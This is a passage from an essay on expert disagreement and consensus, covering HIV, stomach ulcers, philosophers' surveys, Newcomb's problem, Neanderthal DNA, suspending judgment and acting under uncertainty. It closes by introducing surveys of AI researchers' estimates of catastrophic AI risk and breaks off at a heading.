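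The experts must also have converging lines of evidence. If several kinds of microscope show the same pattern in a sample, the pattern is probably real, because a fault in one kind is unlikely to affect the others. Miller requires only *apparent* convergence, since experts can reasonably disagree about how to combine different kinds of evidence. But they must not ignore or suppress contrary evidence.

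Finally, the experts must be socially diverse. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by population studies and by chemical studies of smoke. You then learn that tobacco companies helped pay for every study. The evidence looks just as strong, but you now have another explanation for why the studies agree. Diversity also guards against influences that nobody has thought of, much as random assignment in a drug trial balances out differences that researchers don't know about.

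According to Miller in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, the philosopher Jacob Stegenga thinks that more rigorous ways of assessing evidence can do the same job as diversity, and that too much diversity can even be a hindrance. He may be right about what scientists need, but an outsider can find out who paid for a study much more easily than she can tell whether its methods were rigorous, so diversity is still a useful sign for her.

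Miller's second and third conditions mostly concern independence. If a field meets them, we have reason to expect that its experts' mistakes have a low correlation, but much less reason to think that each expert is accurate. Astrologers could come from many countries, share standards and use several methods that seem to agree, but they have no history of finding out when they are wrong.

### How scientists have gone wrong

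Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, reached similar conclusions by studying scientific mistakes. In her 2019 book *Why Trust Science?*, she argues that there is no single scientific method, and that science deserves trust because of how scientists vet each other's claims. According to Undark's *Why Trust in Science Is Critical*, she calls the resulting knowledge "fundamentally consensual". An interview with her in *Skeptic* magazine covers consensus, method, evidence, values and humility. Values matter partly because scientists with different values are more likely to notice each other's unexamined assumptions.

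One of her examples is the theory that women have a limited supply of energy, so higher education would damage their ability to have children. The American doctor Edward Clarke defended it in 1873 using a handful of cases. Mary Putnam Jacobi, also a doctor, soon collected evidence from far more women and found little support for such claims. Most of the doctors whose opinions counted were men, so Miller's diversity condition would have been a useful warning.

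Another case is American geologists' rejection of continental drift. The Daily Princetonian's *Oreskes discusses trust in scientific findings* (2016) reports a lecture in which Oreskes said that scientists had ignored or discounted evidence in every case she examined. She mostly blamed "methodological fetishism", an excessive attachment to one way of doing science. Many American geologists disliked how Alfred Wegener, the theory's main advocate, argued for it, which made his evidence easier to dismiss. Geologists elsewhere were more receptive.

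Oreskes also denies that some famous mistakes were ever a consensus. Eugenics had many scientific supporters, but Technology and Society's *Book Review* notes that she points to strong criticism at the time from the anthropologist Franz Boas and others. This defense is only partly convincing, because almost every theory has some critics. If a few critics are enough to rule out a consensus, you can excuse nearly any mistake afterwards. The defense needs a way to tell which dissenters matter before you know who was right.

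In earlier work, Oreskes listed five signs of a good theory: observations support it, it makes successful predictions, it survives attempts to refute it, different kinds of evidence converge on it, and it explains a lot. Miller objects that if you could check for these signs yourself, you wouldn't need the consensus, because a minority theory that had them would still be the better one. Consensus matters more in Oreskes's 2019 account, because most people can't check a theory's predictions themselves but can ask whether a varied group of specialists has tried to find fault with it.

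### HIV and stomach ulcers

Nearly all scientists accept that HIV causes AIDS. A few don't, most prominently the biologist Peter Duesberg. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker would therefore say there is no consensus, because he thinks a consensus must be unanimous. Miller shows why this is too strict. If each of 100 experts is 95% likely to accept a claim, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, while the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%.

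The agreement about HIV meets Miller's conditions well. Virologists, epidemiologists and doctors in many countries reached the same conclusion using different methods. One of the best tests came from people with hemophilia, some of whom had caught HIV from contaminated blood products. If hemophilia or its treatment were causing the deaths, patients without HIV should have been dying at a similar rate. Darby and colleagues (1995), in *Mortality before and after HIV infection in the complete UK population of haemophiliacs*, found that among patients with severe hemophilia, about 8 in 1,000 of the uninfected died each year, while the rate among the infected had reached 81 in 1,000 by the early 1990s. Drugs that target the virus later caused a steep fall in deaths.

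From the mid-1950s, doctors agreed for about thirty years that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Some researchers proposed that bacteria were responsible, but they had little influence. In 1984 Barry Marshall deliberately infected himself with the bacteria, then cured himself with antibiotics. In 2005 he and Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize for their work.

Miller identifies influences that kept the mistaken consensus going. An eminent scientist had published what looked like a refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954. Accepted physiology implied that bacteria couldn't live in stomach acid. Drug companies made money from antacids that had to be taken continually, whereas a course of antibiotics would cure patients. These influences were largely separate, but they all favored the same answer.

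Miller uses this case against Tucker, who argues that when people with no shared interest, ideology or bias agree, knowledge is probably the reason. People with different biases can still arrive at the same mistake. (It isn't certain that these were the main causes. The philosopher Kevin Zollman blames extreme opinions and the rapid spread of information, which can lead a field to give up on an alternative too early.)

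An outsider in 1970 would have had trouble spotting the mistake. Doctors shared standards and worked in many countries under different health systems. They fell short on the second condition because they were discounting evidence of bacteria, but an outsider could not easily have told how good that evidence was, since scientists also discount bad arguments, such as Duesberg's.

Reducing acid did help ulcers heal, which seemed to confirm the acid theory. A better clue was that the ulcers often came back when patients stopped taking the drugs. Doctors had good feedback on whether reducing acid relieved ulcers, and they treated it as showing what caused them. HIV researchers tested the cause of AIDS directly, by comparing similar people with and without the virus. Duesberg's critics could also answer him with results, whereas early critics of the bacterial theory of ulcers mostly argued that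 bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach.

### What philosophers believe

The best evidence about agreement in philosophy comes from two surveys by David Bourget and David Chalmers, who run the philosophy database PhilPapers. For the 2009 survey, reported in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014), they invited 1,972 faculty members at 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, to answer 30 questions, and 931 (47%) responded. Respondents could accept an answer, lean towards it or choose one of several other options, such as being undecided.

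The 2020 survey had 100 questions and went to a much broader group of 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 (23%) responded (Bourget and Chalmers, *Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). The table shows the percentage who accepted or leaned towards the main answers to seven questions.

| Question | Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes (non-skeptical realism) | 82% | 80% |
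| Does God exist? | No | 73% | 67% |
| | Yes | 15% | 19% |
| Is free will compatible with determinism? | Yes | 59% | 59% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes | 57% | 52% |
| | No | 27% | 32% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes (moral realism) | 56% | 62% |
| | No | 28% | 26% |
| What makes a belief justified? | Externalism | 43% | 50% |
| | Internalism | 26% | 36% |
| What should you do in Newcomb's problem? | Take both boxes | 31% | 39% |
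| | Take one box | 21% | 31% |

Small changes between the two columns don't mean much, because the surveys covered different groups of philosophers and counted some of the other answers differently. But neither survey shows anything like the agreement among mathematicians about Gödel's theorem. In 2009 the leading answer had more than 80% support on only one of the 30 questions, the one about the external world, and less than 60% on 23 of them.

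Kornblith was right about his own subject. More philosophers accept externalism than internalism, but even if philosophers had a good track record, only an overwhelming majority would justify following them, and externalism falls far short of that.

### Newcomb's problem again

Kornblith's claim about Newcomb's problem is less well supported. Among philosophers who picked a side, about 60% were two-boxers in 2009 and about 56% in 2020. That majority is too small to be a consensus, and it doesn't appear to be growing into one.

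Specialists are a fairer test, since Kornblith was talking about decision theory. In 2009, 61% favored taking both boxes and 26% favored taking one. In 2020, about seven in ten favored both and about one in five favored one. So Kelly was right that specialists lean towards two-boxing. But a sizeable minority still favors one box after half a century of argument, and the apparent increase in two-boxing could easily be due to chance, since each survey included only a few dozen specialists.

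In the 2009 figures, roughly 19 specialists favoured two-boxing and 8 opposed it. Suppose you start with a credence of 0.5 in two-boxing and each specialist is 60% accurate. If their errors were independent, your credence should rise to about 0.99. But these specialists have mostly read the same papers, so their errors are probably correlated, and with a correlation of 0.2 your credence should rise only to about 0.67. If you have no idea how accurate they are on this kind of question, it should stay at 0.5.

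Bourget and Chalmers also asked philosophers to guess the results of the 2009 survey, and many guessed badly. Even an expert's impression that a consensus is emerging in their field is therefore weak evidence that it is.

Newcomb's problem is also unusual for decision theory because experts can't settle the dispute by proof. Both sides accept the same theorems about probability. Running the experiment wouldn't show which side is right either, because both expect one-boxers to end up richer. Two-boxers say that the predictor rewards people who choose irrationally. Kornblith treats decision theory as a field with a good record, but most of that record concerns questions that experts can settle by proof.

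### Whether philosophy needs to converge

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), Chalmers argues that philosophers haven't collectively converged on the truth about the big questions, because the 2009 survey shows that they mostly haven't converged on any answer. By contrast, mathematicians have solved many of the 23 important open problems that David Hilbert listed in 1900, and nearly all their colleagues accept the solutions. Chalmers thinks that most problems on a similar list for philosophy from 1900 would still be open.

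Chalmers credits philosophers with inventing new positions, drawing useful distinctions and showing that some simple theories fail. But he thinks philosophical arguments usually lead to more sophisticated disagreement. When someone presents a valid argument for a surprising conclusion, opponents work out which premise to reject and what else they must then accept or give up.

Chalmers also considers the possibility that philosophy looks less successful than it is because its successful parts become separate fields. Physics, psychology and other sciences were once parts of philosophy, and they separated as people found ways to answer their questions. A question philosophers ask today may therefore get a clear answer one day. But this history doesn't make philosophers' current opinions more reliable, because the methods that answered the earlier questions are now mostly used in the sciences,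 not in philosophy.

In *Disagreement and Philosophical Progress*, Brent Ables (2015) replies that Kornblith is judging philosophy by the wrong standard. Physicists test their theories by experiment and logicians don't, so Ables sees no reason to think that progress means the same thing even in those two fields. All they seem to share is growing agreement, which can't by itself indicate truth. In his view, philosophers examine the foundations of what people think, and each period of history needs different foundations.

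Ables argues that philosophy has progressed by pointing to its effects. It teaches people to question their assumptions, it gave rise to many of the sciences, and without Hegel there would have been no Marx. He rejects the easier argument that philosophy has progressed because hardly anyone now accepts Plato's theory of Forms or Aristotle's defense of slavery, since opinions in fashion change too.

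Ables's criticism of Kornblith's idea of progress is partly right, because growing agreement isn't enough. But logicians and physicists can also discover their mistakes in ways that don't depend on who is more persuasive, which is more important than agreement. Ables doesn't offer an equivalent for philosophy. He even doubts that philosophical problems always have solutions, which makes it harder to justify believing any proposed solution.

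Ables therefore gives good reasons to do philosophy but not to believe its disputed conclusions. Hegel's influence on Marx would have been just as great if Hegel had been wrong about everything. Kornblith can accept this, since he also thinks philosophers should keep arguing.

### Experts who can't agree

If philosophers can't tell who is right, it may seem odd to call any of them experts. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* sets out two versions of this worry. One is that expertise requires knowledge, and wide disagreement among peers may mean that nobody has it. The other is that there may be experts you can't identify. The philosopher Sarah McGrath, whom Lackey quotes, notes that experts are easiest to identify when you have an independent check on who gets things right, and that ethics has no such check.

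Distinguishing two kinds of question partly answers the first worry. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls the questions a field is trying to answer *primary questions*, and questions about the existing evidence and arguments *secondary questions*. Ethicists disagree about whether abortion is wrong, but they mostly agree about which considerations matter, such as the mother's rights and whether a fetus is a person. They can know a great deal about the secondary questions even if none of them knows the answer to the primary one.

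Lackey's answer is to treat experts as advisors, not authorities. On the authority model, which Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski defend, an expert's opinion replaces your own reasons. Their main argument is that you will be right more often this way. Suppose a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to guess green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green only 75% of the time, so they are right 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Mixing your own judgment with an expert's similarly lowers your accuracy below the expert's.

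Lackey replies that you could do even better by following the expert except when you know the expert is wrong. If your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you can tell that something has gone wrong only by comparing the advice with what you already know. The authority model also provides no guidance when two authorities contradict each other. An advisor's opinion is evidence to weigh with your other evidence, though you may have to give it so much weight that you nearly always agree.

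Lackey thinks that on this model you can identify good experts even when they disagree, because you can see who explains the issues clearly, answers questions well and listens to your concerns. Hospitals employ ethics consultants for this sort of help, and few patients expect a consultant to tell them which moral view is correct.

Lackey gives a good account of what experts can offer in a divided field, but it doesn't restore grounds for following them on primary questions. She says you can recognize a helpful advisor even when you can't tell who is right, but an astrologer can also be patient and clear. A good advisor on externalism could teach you all the arguments and still leave you, like Kornblith, with no good reason to believe either side.

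### The fate of the Neanderthals

Most of the divided questions so far have come from fields with poor records, but good scientists disagree too. Tebben (2013) argues in *Peer Disagreement and the Limits of Coherent Error Attribution* that true peers are most likely to be leading researchers in mature fields, because they have much the same evidence and agree about how to reason from it.

In *Persistent disagreement* (2010), Elgin imagines two equally good paleontologists, Jack and Jill, who disagree about the Neanderthals. Jack thinks they couldn't compete and died out. Jill thinks they evolved into later humans whose descendants are alive today. The evidence is sparse and ambiguous. Their opinions are also connected to their views on how Neanderthals made tools, how they organized their communities and how well they resisted disease, all of which are controversial.

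Paleontologists are good at tasks such as identifying bones and working out which of two layers of rock is older. If you followed Kornblith's rule, you would trust them on those questions and suspend belief about the Neanderthals, because paleontologists were divided about them. But if 80% of paleontologists had agreed with Jack, their record with bones and rocks would have been a poor guide to whether that majority was right, because nothing had ever tested their judgments about who had children with whom tens of thousands of years ago. A skeleton with a mixture of features might come from a mixed family or just belong to an unusual individual.

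Geneticists eventually supplied a test. In *Neandertal DNA Sequences and the Origin of Modern Humans*, Krings and colleagues (1997) recovered a short piece of mitochondrial DNA from a Neanderthal bone. On average, it differed from the same piece in living people more than three times as much as living people's differed from each other. This seemed to favor Jack, but people inherit mitochondrial DNA only from their mothers. If a Neanderthal man had children with a modern human woman, they would inherit none of his. A Neanderthal woman's would also disappear if her female line died out.

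In 2010, the year Elgin's essay appeared, Green and colleagues published *A Draft Sequence of the Neandertal Genome*, which covered DNA from both parents. They compared it with the genomes of five living people, two from Africa and three from elsewhere. Take the places where a French person and a Yoruba person from West Africa have different versions of the DNA, and the Neanderthal has the newer one. If Neanderthals left no descendants, the Neanderthal should match each of them about equally often. You can measure any imbalance with

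*D* = (matches with the French person − matches with the Yoruba person) / (all matches)

which should be close to zero. Green and colleagues found that Neanderthals consistently matched people from outside Africa more often than Africans. They estimated that 1% to 4% of the DNA of people outside Africa came from Neanderthals. Later studies put it at around 2%.

Another possible explanation was that the ancestors of non-Africans came from a part of Africa whose people were already more closely related to Neanderthals. Fu and colleagues (2015) made this much less plausible in *An early modern human from Romania with a recent Neanderthal ancestor*. They analyzed the jawbone of a man who lived about 40,000 years ago, and found that 6% to 9% of his DNA came from Neanderthals. Some of it was in very long unbroken stretches. Since these stretches get shorter with each generation, he must have had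 a Neanderthal ancestor only four to six generations back.

Jack was right that Neanderthals disappeared as a separate population, but he was wrong to call them a dead end, because they have living descendants, as Jill said. If Jill thought they had simply turned into modern humans, she was wrong too, since nearly all of our ancestry comes from elsewhere. Splitting your credence evenly between their two theories would have been a mistake, just as it would have been a mistake for Danny to forget that he and Janice might both have the wrong answer.

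### Feedback on fields and on questions

You can therefore ask about feedback at two levels. *Field-level feedback* shows how often a field's experts are right about the questions they have been able to check. *Question-level feedback* bears on the question you care about. Before 1997, paleontologists had plenty of field-level feedback but almost no question-level feedback on whether Neanderthals had left descendants.

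If you judged experts only by their field, you would trust political experts too little on some questions, and physicists and decision theorists too much on others. Political experts have a poor record overall, but a question about whether a government will fall by December gets a clear answer by then. Physicists have one of the best records of any field, but that record gives them little help in choosing between interpretations of quantum mechanics that predict the same experimental results. Newcomb's problem is in a similar position within decision theory.

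Question-level feedback can arrive very late. In 1856, workers found the bones that gave Neanderthals their name, more than 150 years before Green and colleagues published the genome. For most of that time, nobody could have known that the answer would come from genetics. So people may eventually answer a question that nobody can test now, and suspending belief about it needn't be permanent. But the hope of a future test gave neither Jack nor Jill a reason to be confident in the meantime.

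Late feedback may also be weak evidence of who had the better judgment. The DNA was clear, relevant and independent of how anyone had interpreted the bones, but it settled only one question, and either paleontologist could have been nearly right by luck. Paleontologists can learn more by rechecking the old arguments to see which kinds of evidence had supported the right answer. This is easier if people wrote down their predictions. If Jack and Jill had each done so in 1990 for Neanderthal DNA, neither could have claimed in 2010 to have meant a little interbreeding all along.

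## What suspending belief means for inquiry and action

Jack and Jill might have stopped digging if they had followed Kornblith's advice and suspended belief about the Neanderthals. Kornblith thinks philosophers should keep working on questions even while they suspend belief about the answers, but it isn't obvious what would motivate them or what they could honestly publish. People also have to make decisions while experts are still arguing.

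### Three accounts of suspension

You can't suspend belief about a question you have never considered, but considering it isn't enough. Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, discusses an example from the philosopher Matthew McGrath in which someone starts to think about a question and then faints. He has no belief about the answer, but only because fainting interrupted him. To suspend belief, you have to be undecided in response to the question.

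Jane Friedman used a similar example of interruption in *Suspended judgment*, but she now goes further and thinks that the man was already suspending judgment when he began to wonder. On her account, suspension is an attitude towards a question. You can believe *that* it will rain or suspend judgment about *whether* it will. You can suspend judgment about what the Earth's core is made of without having heard of sulfur, so suspension can't consist of an attitude towards every possible answer.

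In *Why Suspend Judging?* (Friedman 2017), Friedman argues that everyone who inquires into a question suspends judgment about it, and that everyone who suspends judgment is in an inquiring state of mind. She compares suspension to curiosity, which involves at least a mild interest in the answer, even if you never do anything to find it. Suppose you know that your keys are in your tennis bag, but you forget and spend twenty minutes wondering where they are. When you remember, you feel that something went wrong. Friedman explains that wondering involves suspending judgment, so you were treating a question as open when you already knew the answer.

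McGrath objects that you can suspend judgment without any curiosity. Suppose you have to decide next week whether to fire someone, and you make yourself lose interest until then so that you won't jump to a conclusion. Friedman replies that if you lost all interest, you would no longer be suspending judgment. This seems too strict. Someone who has studied the arguments about externalism, found them inconclusive and grown bored with them is in a different position from someone who has never heard of externalism. *Being neutral* avoids the problem by treating agnosticism, inquiry and suspension of judgment as three different ways of being neutral.

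Other philosophers describe suspension in terms of credence. On one account, you suspend belief when you have a middling credence, such as 0.5. A broader version counts every credence between 0 and 1, so you would suspend belief about nearly everything. Friedman has argued that you may sometimes suspend belief in a claim when your credence should be 0, though *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) replies that her argument relies on two different notions of rationality. On another account, you suspend belief when your evidence doesn't support any single number, so your credence is a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8.

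A fair coin and an untested theory show how the accounts differ. You know that the coin is fair, so your credence that it will land heads is exactly 0.5. You have no idea whether the theory, that a certain deep-sea fish navigates by magnetism, is true, but if you had to give a number, you might say 0.5 again. If you then learn that the coin is slightly bent and lands heads 51% of the time, you should prefer a bet on heads to the same bet on tails. But if you learn that a distant relative of the fish may be able to sense magnetism, you might still have no preference between betting for and against the theory. A range of credences can explain this. It might move from 0.2–0.8 to 0.21–0.81, which still includes numbers on both sides of 0.5.

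Defenders of a single credence can say that the difference is how stable the number is. One good experiment could raise your credence in the theory to 0.95, but seeing a coin you know is fair land heads several times shouldn't change your credence about the next toss. That is true, but it doesn't explain why slight evidence leaves you without a preference. On Friedman's account, the numbers don't determine whether you suspend judgment. You suspend judgment about both the coin and the fish if you have any interest in the answers, and about neither if you don't.

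A range of credences works especially well when experts have no track record. For example, the 7 to 3 split left your credence between 0.50 and 0.89. Friedman's account better explains why people who suspend belief keep investigating. You can accept both points, because how likely you think a claim is differs from how much you want to know the answer.

### Convictions and motives

People's opinions about politics, religion and philosophy are an important part of who they are. If they suspended belief about everything controversial, they might seem to have no convictions left. Elgin complains that conciliationism makes people spineless. Van Inwagen points out that the theories of Plato, Locke and Marx profoundly affected history, and thinks the world would be very different if everyone who encountered philosophy had become a skeptic.

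Friedman's account partly answers this objection, because wanting to know something is a reason to investigate it. The detective who can't decide between Lefty and Righty has more reason to keep investigating than one who is already certain. But curiosity doesn't explain why anyone would spend a career defending one answer.

Carter, in *On Behalf of Controversial View Agnosticism*, agrees that you shouldn't believe either side when experts are about evenly divided on a question central to their subject. But he thinks you can still *suspect* that one side is right. For example, if you lean slightly towards answer B on a multiple-choice test, you suspect that B is correct but don't believe it, and you wouldn't be surprised to be wrong. Carter thinks that suspicion gives more weight to having the truth than to avoiding error, while belief does the opposite.

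Carter's main example is Mette, a doctoral student who finds the case for Platonism about abstract objects (roughly, the view that things like numbers exist) a little stronger than the case against it. He thinks she should suspect that Platonism is true. Suspicions can be part of someone's identity and can guide action. If you have to act on either a claim or its denial, it makes more sense to act on your suspicion than to toss a coin.

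But Mette knows that about half the experts lean the other way, whereas nobody has contradicted the person taking the test. On the equal weight view, the experts' opinions should leave Mette with hardly any reason to favor Platonism. Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief*, makes a similar point about Sanford Goldberg's suggestion that philosophers should only speculate, that is, regard their view as more likely than not while admitting that the evidence doesn't justify belief. If three theories of ethics are equally popular, a conciliationist's credence in each should be about a third, so none is more likely than not. Carter's answer therefore works only if your leaning survives taking other people's opinions into account.

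Zach Barnett thinks philosophers should hold whichever view seems right to them when they set aside the evidence from other philosophers' agreement and disagreement. He compares this to an optical illusion in which two patches of the same gray look different even after you learn that they match. Suppose a philosopher named Pat finds the arguments for physicalism convincing, but most of her colleagues come to accept dualism. She may then think that dualism is more likely to be true. But physicalism still seems right to her when she thinks about the arguments, so Barnett thinks she can sincerely defend it.

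To show that defending a view you think is probably false can make sense, Barnett imagines a team of five people who solve logic problems. Each works alone, then they vote in turn, and the team submits the majority's answer. Vi is right 90% of the time and the others are right 75% of the time, all independently. You get one answer, and then Vi votes for the opposite. Your odds of being right are now

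(0.75/0.25) × (0.1/0.9) = 1/3

so you should be only 25% confident in your answer. But you should still vote for it. If everyone copies Vi, the team will be right 90% of the time, and if everyone votes for their own answer, it will be right about 93% of the time.

Barnett also thinks that a leaning can be rational or irrational. Suppose Basil and Sage take a drug that makes them get half of hard logic problems wrong. Basil solves a problem correctly, while Sage loses track of a negation. Both should have a credence of 0.5 in the answer. But if they ignore the drug, only Basil leans towards what the premises support. People shouldn't ignore every doubt about their own judgment, though. A philosopher who learns that she overrates elegant theories should correct for this bias, because doing so makes her more accurate and still leaves philosophers plenty of room to disagree.

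This account explains well how Kornblith could keep arguing for externalism without believing it. It also gives him a motive, since Barnett thinks many philosophers work more creatively on views that seem right to them. But it doesn't restore ordinary conviction. Barnett admits that Pat's commitment is not fully sincere in one way, because she thinks the other side is more likely to be right.

### Using a claim without believing it

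Elgin thinks the debate about disagreement should be about acceptance rather than belief, because you can choose what you *accept* but not what you believe. Asking whether you should suspend belief is therefore like asking whether you should be less than six feet tall. *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* explains that to accept a claim is to be willing to use it as a premise, or as a basis for action when your aim is to find something out.

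Elgin imagines that Jack becomes a conciliationist and stops accepting any claim that other paleontologists dispute. This leaves him very little to reason with, and if all his colleagues did the same, their field would have few premises about its own subject. She thinks experts may go on accepting disputed claims if the evidence is unclear and both sides are competent, but that they must stay open to new evidence against their views.

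Elgin is probably right that researchers need premises, but her comparison of belief to height is less convincing. Beliefs, unlike height, respond to reasons, so you can criticize someone for believing a rumor even if he didn't choose to believe it. It can therefore make sense to ask both what Jack should accept and what he should believe.

The philosopher Will Fleisher proposes *endorsement* as the attitude researchers take towards a theory for the sake of inquiry. In *Publishing Without (Some) Belief* (2020), he applies a similar idea to journal articles. According to *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing* (Buckwalter 2022), Fleisher distinguishes claims that add to the evidence everyone relies on from claims an author makes to promote a useful debate. Authors should believe the first kind but needn't believe the second. A psychologist could therefore argue for a theory she doubts, but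 she couldn't present data she thinks are fraudulent.

### What a field gains when some members hold out

Suppose there are two theories about some disease, and everyone agrees that the first is 60% likely to be right and the second 40%. Ten researchers can each work on one theory. A researcher who works on the correct one has a 20% chance of finding decisive evidence, independently of the others. If all ten work on the first theory, the chance that somebody succeeds is

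0.6 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 0.54

If six work on the first and four on the second, it is

0.6 × (1 − 0.8⁶) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8⁴) = 0.68

The field does better when some people work on the less likely theory. They don't need to believe the theory to work on it, since all ten researchers in this example have the same credences.

It may help if some researchers really are committed to the less likely theory. *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* cites an experiment by Nemeth and colleagues (2001), who found that groups with genuine dissenters did better than groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Other psychologists argue that people are better at finding reasons for their own side, so a group that contains both sides will consider a wider range of arguments. Both points support having some commitment to a view, but that commitment could be a leaning, in Barnett's sense, or acceptance, in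 Elgin's, rather than belief.

Kirk Lougheed, a philosopher who has written about the benefits of disagreement, discusses the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis. In the nineteenth century, Semmelweis told his students to wash their hands before delivering babies, and far fewer mothers caught childbed fever. Other doctors rejected his idea, but he persisted, and medicine eventually benefited. His case is a good example of useful stubbornness but a poor model for most disputed questions, because he had seen the results of handwashing. We are also more likely to remember the dissenters who turned out to be right.

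Even when holding out helps a field, this doesn't show that the dissenter's belief is justified. Christensen made this point before Elgin published her argument. He accepted that some kinds of inquiry may work best when researchers are irrationally confident in their favorite theories, but he thought this benefit wouldn't make their confidence rational. If paleontology gains when Jack and Jill both hold out, that gain can't be a reason to think Neanderthals died out, because it would be an equally good reason to think they didn't.

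One of Kelly's cases also shows that good reasons for belief don't depend on what is useful to you. If a reliable friend tells you the ending of a film you plan to watch, you are justified in believing her, even though you didn't want to know and the belief spoils the film.

Lougheed and Robert Simpson reply that helping a community find the truth is an indirect epistemic reason, one that still concerns truth and knowledge rather than money or comfort. *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* adds that Christensen simply assumes that such reasons can't make it rational to hold a view. This reply is fair for acceptance, because you can choose a policy for its results, and finding the truth later is a good result. But it doesn't give anyone a reason to think a particular claim is true now, which is what Kornblith is asking about.

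Dissenters also can't easily tell whether keeping their view will help their field or slow it down. *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* calls this the strongest objection to her view and suggests judging general rules rather than individual decisions. That seems sensible, because historians can study whether fields do better when they tolerate dissent, even though nobody could have known in advance what Semmelweis would achieve.

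### What experts can publish

Wesley Buckwalter thinks authors should believe the central claims they publish. He argues that this encourages them to match their claims to the evidence, and that research depends on readers trusting authors to be sincere. He doesn't show that researchers generally accept this rule, and says nobody has systematically investigated whether they do.

The physicist William Henry Bragg wrote in 1907 and 1908 that gamma rays and X-rays might be, or almost surely were, made of matter. In private, he said only that this seemed the best model available and that he had "no right to claim more". Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright use the case to argue that scientists needn't believe their conclusions, but Buckwalter thinks Bragg's careful wording in some of his articles shows he was trying to claim only what he believed.

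Buckwalter recommends that researchers qualify conclusions they can't bring themselves to believe. Someone who doesn't believe that we live in a computer simulation could still write that the evidence strongly suggests we do, if she thinks it does. His rule is therefore easier to combine with suspending belief than it first appears. Kornblith could publish a new argument for externalism and say that it avoids the usual objections, because he can believe that without believing externalism. In Goldman's terms, he would be answering a secondary question while suspending belief about the primary one.

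The table applies each view to a philosopher who suspends belief about externalism. Carter and Elgin aren't mainly concerned with publishing, so their rows show what their views seem to imply.

| View | What she may write | What she may not write |
|---|---|---|
| Carter: suspicion | "I suspect that externalism is true," if she still leans that way | "I believe that externalism is true" |
| Barnett: leaning, with others' opinions set aside | "Externalism is true," as her contribution to the debate | That externalism is probably true once you count other philosophers' opinions |
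| Elgin: acceptance | "Externalism is true, so it follows that..." | That the evidence settles the matter, or that her opponents are irrational |
| Fleisher: endorsement | "We should be externalists," as an entry into the debate | Supporting evidence that she doesn't believe |
| Buckwalter: belief | "This argument supports externalism," if she believes that | "Externalism is true," without qualification |

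Barnett's and Fleisher's rules work well if readers know how to interpret a philosopher's writing. Other philosophers may understand that "externalism is true" is a move in a debate, but a journalist or a judge may take it as a report of what an expert believes. Buckwalter's rule is safer in fields whose articles reach the public. It also helps anyone counting experts' opinions, who could otherwise easily count an author as a supporter of a view she argues for but doubts.

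### Acting before anyone knows

The view you should argue for can differ from the view you should act on. Barnett imagines Holly, one of fifty doctors who treat and study the same illness. Forty-five think drug X works better, while she and four others favor drug Y. In past disputes, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Barnett thinks Holly should give her patients X but may research Y. Similarly, an expert who disagrees with nearly all the others about a policy should argue for his view on a committee, where colleagues can correct him. But if he were a governor who could decide alone, he should follow the majority.

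Holly can rely on the majority's record. Without a record, you may have to act while suspending belief, and the most common mistake is to treat the claim as improbable. Suppose geologists disagree about whether the hillside above your factory will collapse in the next ten years. Nobody has tested their methods on this kind of slope, so you suspend belief. Your credence in a collapse is a range from 0.1 to 0.6. A collapse would cost you $10 million, and you could prevent it by installing drains for $500,000.

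If you do nothing, your expected loss is the probability of a collapse times $10 million, which is $1 million at 0.1 and $6 million at 0.6. The expected loss is more than the cost of the drains throughout that range, so installing them is the better choice even though you don't believe that the hill will collapse. Doing nothing because the experts disagree would make sense only if you thought the chance of a collapse was below 5%.

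Now suppose that drains won't work on this slope, and the only protection is a wall that costs $4 million. Building it is worthwhile if the chance of a collapse is above 40%, and your range spans that figure. If you use the middle of the range, 0.35, the expected loss without the wall is $3.5 million, less than the wall costs, so you should leave the hill alone. If you want to avoid the worst expected loss, you should build the wall, because the expected loss at the top of the range is $6 million. Suspending belief doesn't determine which rule to use. The cautious rule is more attractive when a loss would be permanent, as in some arguments for precaution about AI, but it can also make you spend a lot on dangers that don't exist.

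You may have a third option. Suppose that, for $200,000, engineers could drill into the hill and find out for certain whether it will collapse, in time for you to build the wall if you need it.

| Option | Expected cost if the chance is 0.1 | Expected cost if the chance is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1 million | $6 million |
| Build the wall now | $4 million | $4 million |
| Drill, then build only if necessary | $0.6 million | $2.6 million |

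Drilling is the best choice at every credence in the range, so the conflict disappears. Suspending belief can therefore be a good reason to pay for better evidence. But often no such test is available, or its results would come too late. You then have to choose between the cautious rule and the middle of the range, or look for a cheaper, reversible step, such as moving the most valuable machines out of the factory.

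The width of the range matters too. If your credence that the hill will collapse ran from 0.01 to 0.99, the cheap drains wouldn't be the best choice across the whole range, because at 0.01 doing nothing has an expected cost of only $100,000. A geologist who can't say whether the hill will collapse may still show that the chance is at least 5%, which would be enough to decide about the drains.

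## What experts say about catastrophic risk from AI, and which of their forecasts have been tested

The owner of the factory below the hillside could pay engineers to drill and find out whether the slope was safe, but nobody can run a similar test to find out whether advanced AI will destroy humanity. AI researchers disagree widely about the risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered a question about it in a 2023 survey. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

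AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An outcome in which everyone survived would still count if people had permanently lost power over their future. The question had no deadline. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

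### What the surveys found

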